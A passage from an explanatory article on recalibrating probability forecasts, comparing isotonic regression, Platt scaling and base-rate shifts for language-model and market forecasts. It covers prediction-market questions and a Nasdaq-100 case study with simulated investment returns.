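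This method beat isotonic regression on all seven models, by 0.003 to 0.007. A version trained only on outcomes matched isotonic regression on one model and beat it on the other six, and adding human forecasts improved the scores by another 0.001 to 0.003. Much of the advantage therefore comes from using the text. An isotonic map gives the same correction to every question with a 70% forecast, whether it concerns an election or a product launch. For Claude Sonnet 4, the area under the ROC curve was 0.723 for the raw forecasts, 0.724 after isotonic regression and 0.742 with the new method. The new method also had more training data, with 7,824 questions, and its scores are averages over the five training runs that did best on validation questions.

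Dai and colleagues then applied the same corrections to 3,208 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market. Isotonic regression raised the ECE of Qwen3 32B from 0.097 to 0.141 and its Brier score from 0.238 to 0.244. Platt scaling did slightly worse on both measures. For Qwen3 8B, both corrections raised the ECE and left the Brier score unchanged.

The likely reason is a changed base rate. The maps were fitted to questions that usually ended in "no", so they lowered most forecasts. On Kalshi, the recalibrated forecasts fell on the right side of 50% for only about 60% of questions, compared with more than 80% on the first test set. If most of those forecasts were below 50%, about 40% of the Kalshi questions ended in "yes", and pulling forecasts down towards 17% does harm there. The adjustment for label shift could repair the overall level, but only if nothing else about how forecasts relate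 to outcomes had changed. The topics had also changed, since more than half of the Kalshi questions were about finance, while most of the original ones were about politics.

### Fitting in time order

A forecaster who refits a map as outcomes arrive has to use only outcomes known at the time of each forecast. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, studied 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. They fitted the correction for each question only to questions whose outcomes were known before its forecast date, and left forecasts uncorrected until 150 outcomes were available.

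The existing forecasts scored 0.07556 after isotonic regression and 0.07573 after Platt scaling. This comparison doesn't test recalibration of language models, because it didn't include any. The gap of 0.00017 is also no evidence that either method is better, since chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.00016 in a sample of this size if the two corrected forecasts typically differ by two percentage points. Platt scaling may have done better here than in Dai and colleagues' test because its curve used log-odds and could differ between sources.

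Tiwari and colleagues used isotonic regression again as the last step of their main method, which combines the existing forecast with those of four language models. This step improved the combination's score slightly, from 0.07384 to 0.07319, when they evaluated it in time order. To keep later information out, they fitted each map to the combined forecasts as they would have been on their original dates, without recomputing them using weights learned later.

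Using only known outcomes can also introduce bias. Suppose you ask 100 questions on January 1 about whether various events will happen by the end of the year, and 20 of the events happen, spread evenly over the months. On July 1 you know ten outcomes, and all ten are "yes", because a "no" isn't certain until December 31. A map fitted to those ten would return 100% for every forecast. To avoid this, you can leave out every question whose deadline hasn't passed, even if you already know its answer.

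**Repeated questions** cause a different problem. The 4,974 questions came from only 4,119 separate events or series, because some events appeared several times, for example with forecasts made on different dates. If the three highest forecasts in a calibration set all concern the same election and the favourite wins, PAV puts them in a block at 100%, just as it would for three unrelated events, although they share one outcome. Random folds can also put forecasts for the same election in both the fitting and test data. Tiwari and colleagues allowed for repeats in their confidence intervals and kept related questions from appearing in both their main data and a later test set. On that test set of 1,173 questions, the gain of their whole method was 0.00227, with a 95% interval from −0.00040 to 0.00494.

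### The Nasdaq-100

Forecasting stock prices involves all of these difficulties. In *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?*, Zając and Dyrek (2026) asked every Friday whether the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, would close lower four weeks later. One set of forecasts came from Jev, a model that takes text or data and returns a probability for a yes-or-no question. Earlier work had reported that Jev was well calibrated on benchmark questions.

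Before using Jev, they had to find out when its training data ended. They gave it pairs of statements about past market events, one true and one false, and compared the probabilities it gave them. The gap was 0.91 for events in March 2023 and close to zero by early 2025. Forecasts for earlier weeks could draw on knowledge of what happened, and a map fitted to them would have the same flaw as one fitted to a model's training cases. The test therefore used only forecasts from January 2025 onwards, which left 88 weeks.

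With the week's headlines as input, Jev's forecasts of the probability that the index would fall over four weeks averaged 48%, but the index fell in about 38% of those periods. The forecasts stayed between 45% and 54%. Their Brier score was 0.247, worse than the 0.235 from forecasting the historical frequency every week.

Zając and Dyrek refitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression each week, using only forecasts whose outcomes were already known. The first maps were fitted to 26 pairs of forecasts and outcomes, and the last to 87. Over the weeks when the maps were available, both corrections did worse than the historical frequency. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.246 to 0.280, depending on the method and the input, compared with 0.234 to 0.239 for the historical frequency.

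The coin-toss formula predicts about this much damage. Jev's forecasts carried almost no information about which weeks would be followed by a fall. For such forecasts, an isotonic fit to 26 independent outcomes adds 0.035 to the expected Brier score, and a fit to 87 adds 0.014. The market outcomes weren't independent because the four-week periods overlap, so 26 weeks contain only six or seven separate periods, and the whole test contains about 22.

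A simpler correction worked much better. It subtracts the average log-odds of Jev's past forecasts from each new forecast's log-odds and adds the log-odds of the historical frequency since 1990. With an average forecast of 48% and a historical frequency of 36.5%, a forecast of 54% becomes 42%, and one of 45% becomes 34%. The Brier score fell to 0.236, and the ECE fell from 0.101 to 0.015.

This correction doesn't use the test period's outcomes. Its anchor comes from 35 years of prices, which an isotonic map fitted to Jev's forecasts can't use because Jev's usable forecasts start in 2025. The correction worked partly because the frequency of falls in the test period happened to be close to the long-run average. It only brought Jev level with the historical frequency, since shifting every forecast by the same amount can't add information.

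Zając and Dyrek simulated how the correction would affect an investor who divides money between the index and Treasury bills. The investor puts half the amount given by the Kelly rule, which sets the size of a bet from its probabilities, into the index. With the raw forecasts, the investor held almost no shares and earned 3.1% a year. With the shifted forecasts, the investor earned 14.5%, close to the 15.3% from holding only the index.

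They also had a much longer record for a statistical model that estimates whether the market is in a calm or a turbulent phase. Over 1,771 weeks from 1992 to 2026, its Brier score was 0.232 raw, 0.234 after isotonic regression and 0.235 after Platt scaling. Isotonic regression cut its ECE from 0.031 to 0.014 by moving forecasts towards the overall frequency. Starting in 1999, an investor using the raw forecasts would have earned 12.2% a year, compared with 10.3% using the isotonic forecasts and 10.7% holding the index, although these differences could be due to chance.

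The statistical model was useful mainly for warning of falls of more than 10%, which followed about 4.5% of weeks. Its raw probabilities for these falls were close to the observed frequencies, but the recalibrated ones were too high in the riskiest weeks. Large falls come in clusters, so even decades of data contain few separate episodes. In Jev's test period, only two weeks preceded such a fall, and both came shortly before the April 2025 crash. Jev's average forecast for these falls was 24% with headlines as input. Subtracting a constant from the log-odds could correct that, but two positive cases from one crash are too few to fit a useful isotonic map.

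### When several things change at once

The main tests by Gatti and by Dai and colleagues score the same predictions on the same new cases before and after correction, which isolates the effect of the correction. They can therefore show that a particular map helped or failed on those cases, but not why, because other factors that might explain the result changed at the same time or were never varied.

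In the Kalshi result, for example, the platform, the topics and probably the share of "yes" answers all changed together. To separate their effects, you would score four versions of the same forecasts on the same Kalshi questions: the raw forecasts, the old isotonic map, the raw forecasts shifted to the new base rate, and a new isotonic map fitted to earlier Kalshi questions. If the shifted forecasts did as well as the new map, the base rate would be the main problem. If the new map did clearly better, the relationship between forecasts and outcomes must have changed in some other way. Zając and Dyrek came closest to this design, because they included both a shift and a map.

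But they had very few outcomes. A correction that moves every forecast from 47.5% to the true probability of 37.5% needs about 375 independent outcomes before its average gain in Brier score is twice its standard error. An insurer with 100,000 policies can collect that many in a year, but collecting 375 four-week periods of stock market data would take about 29 years.
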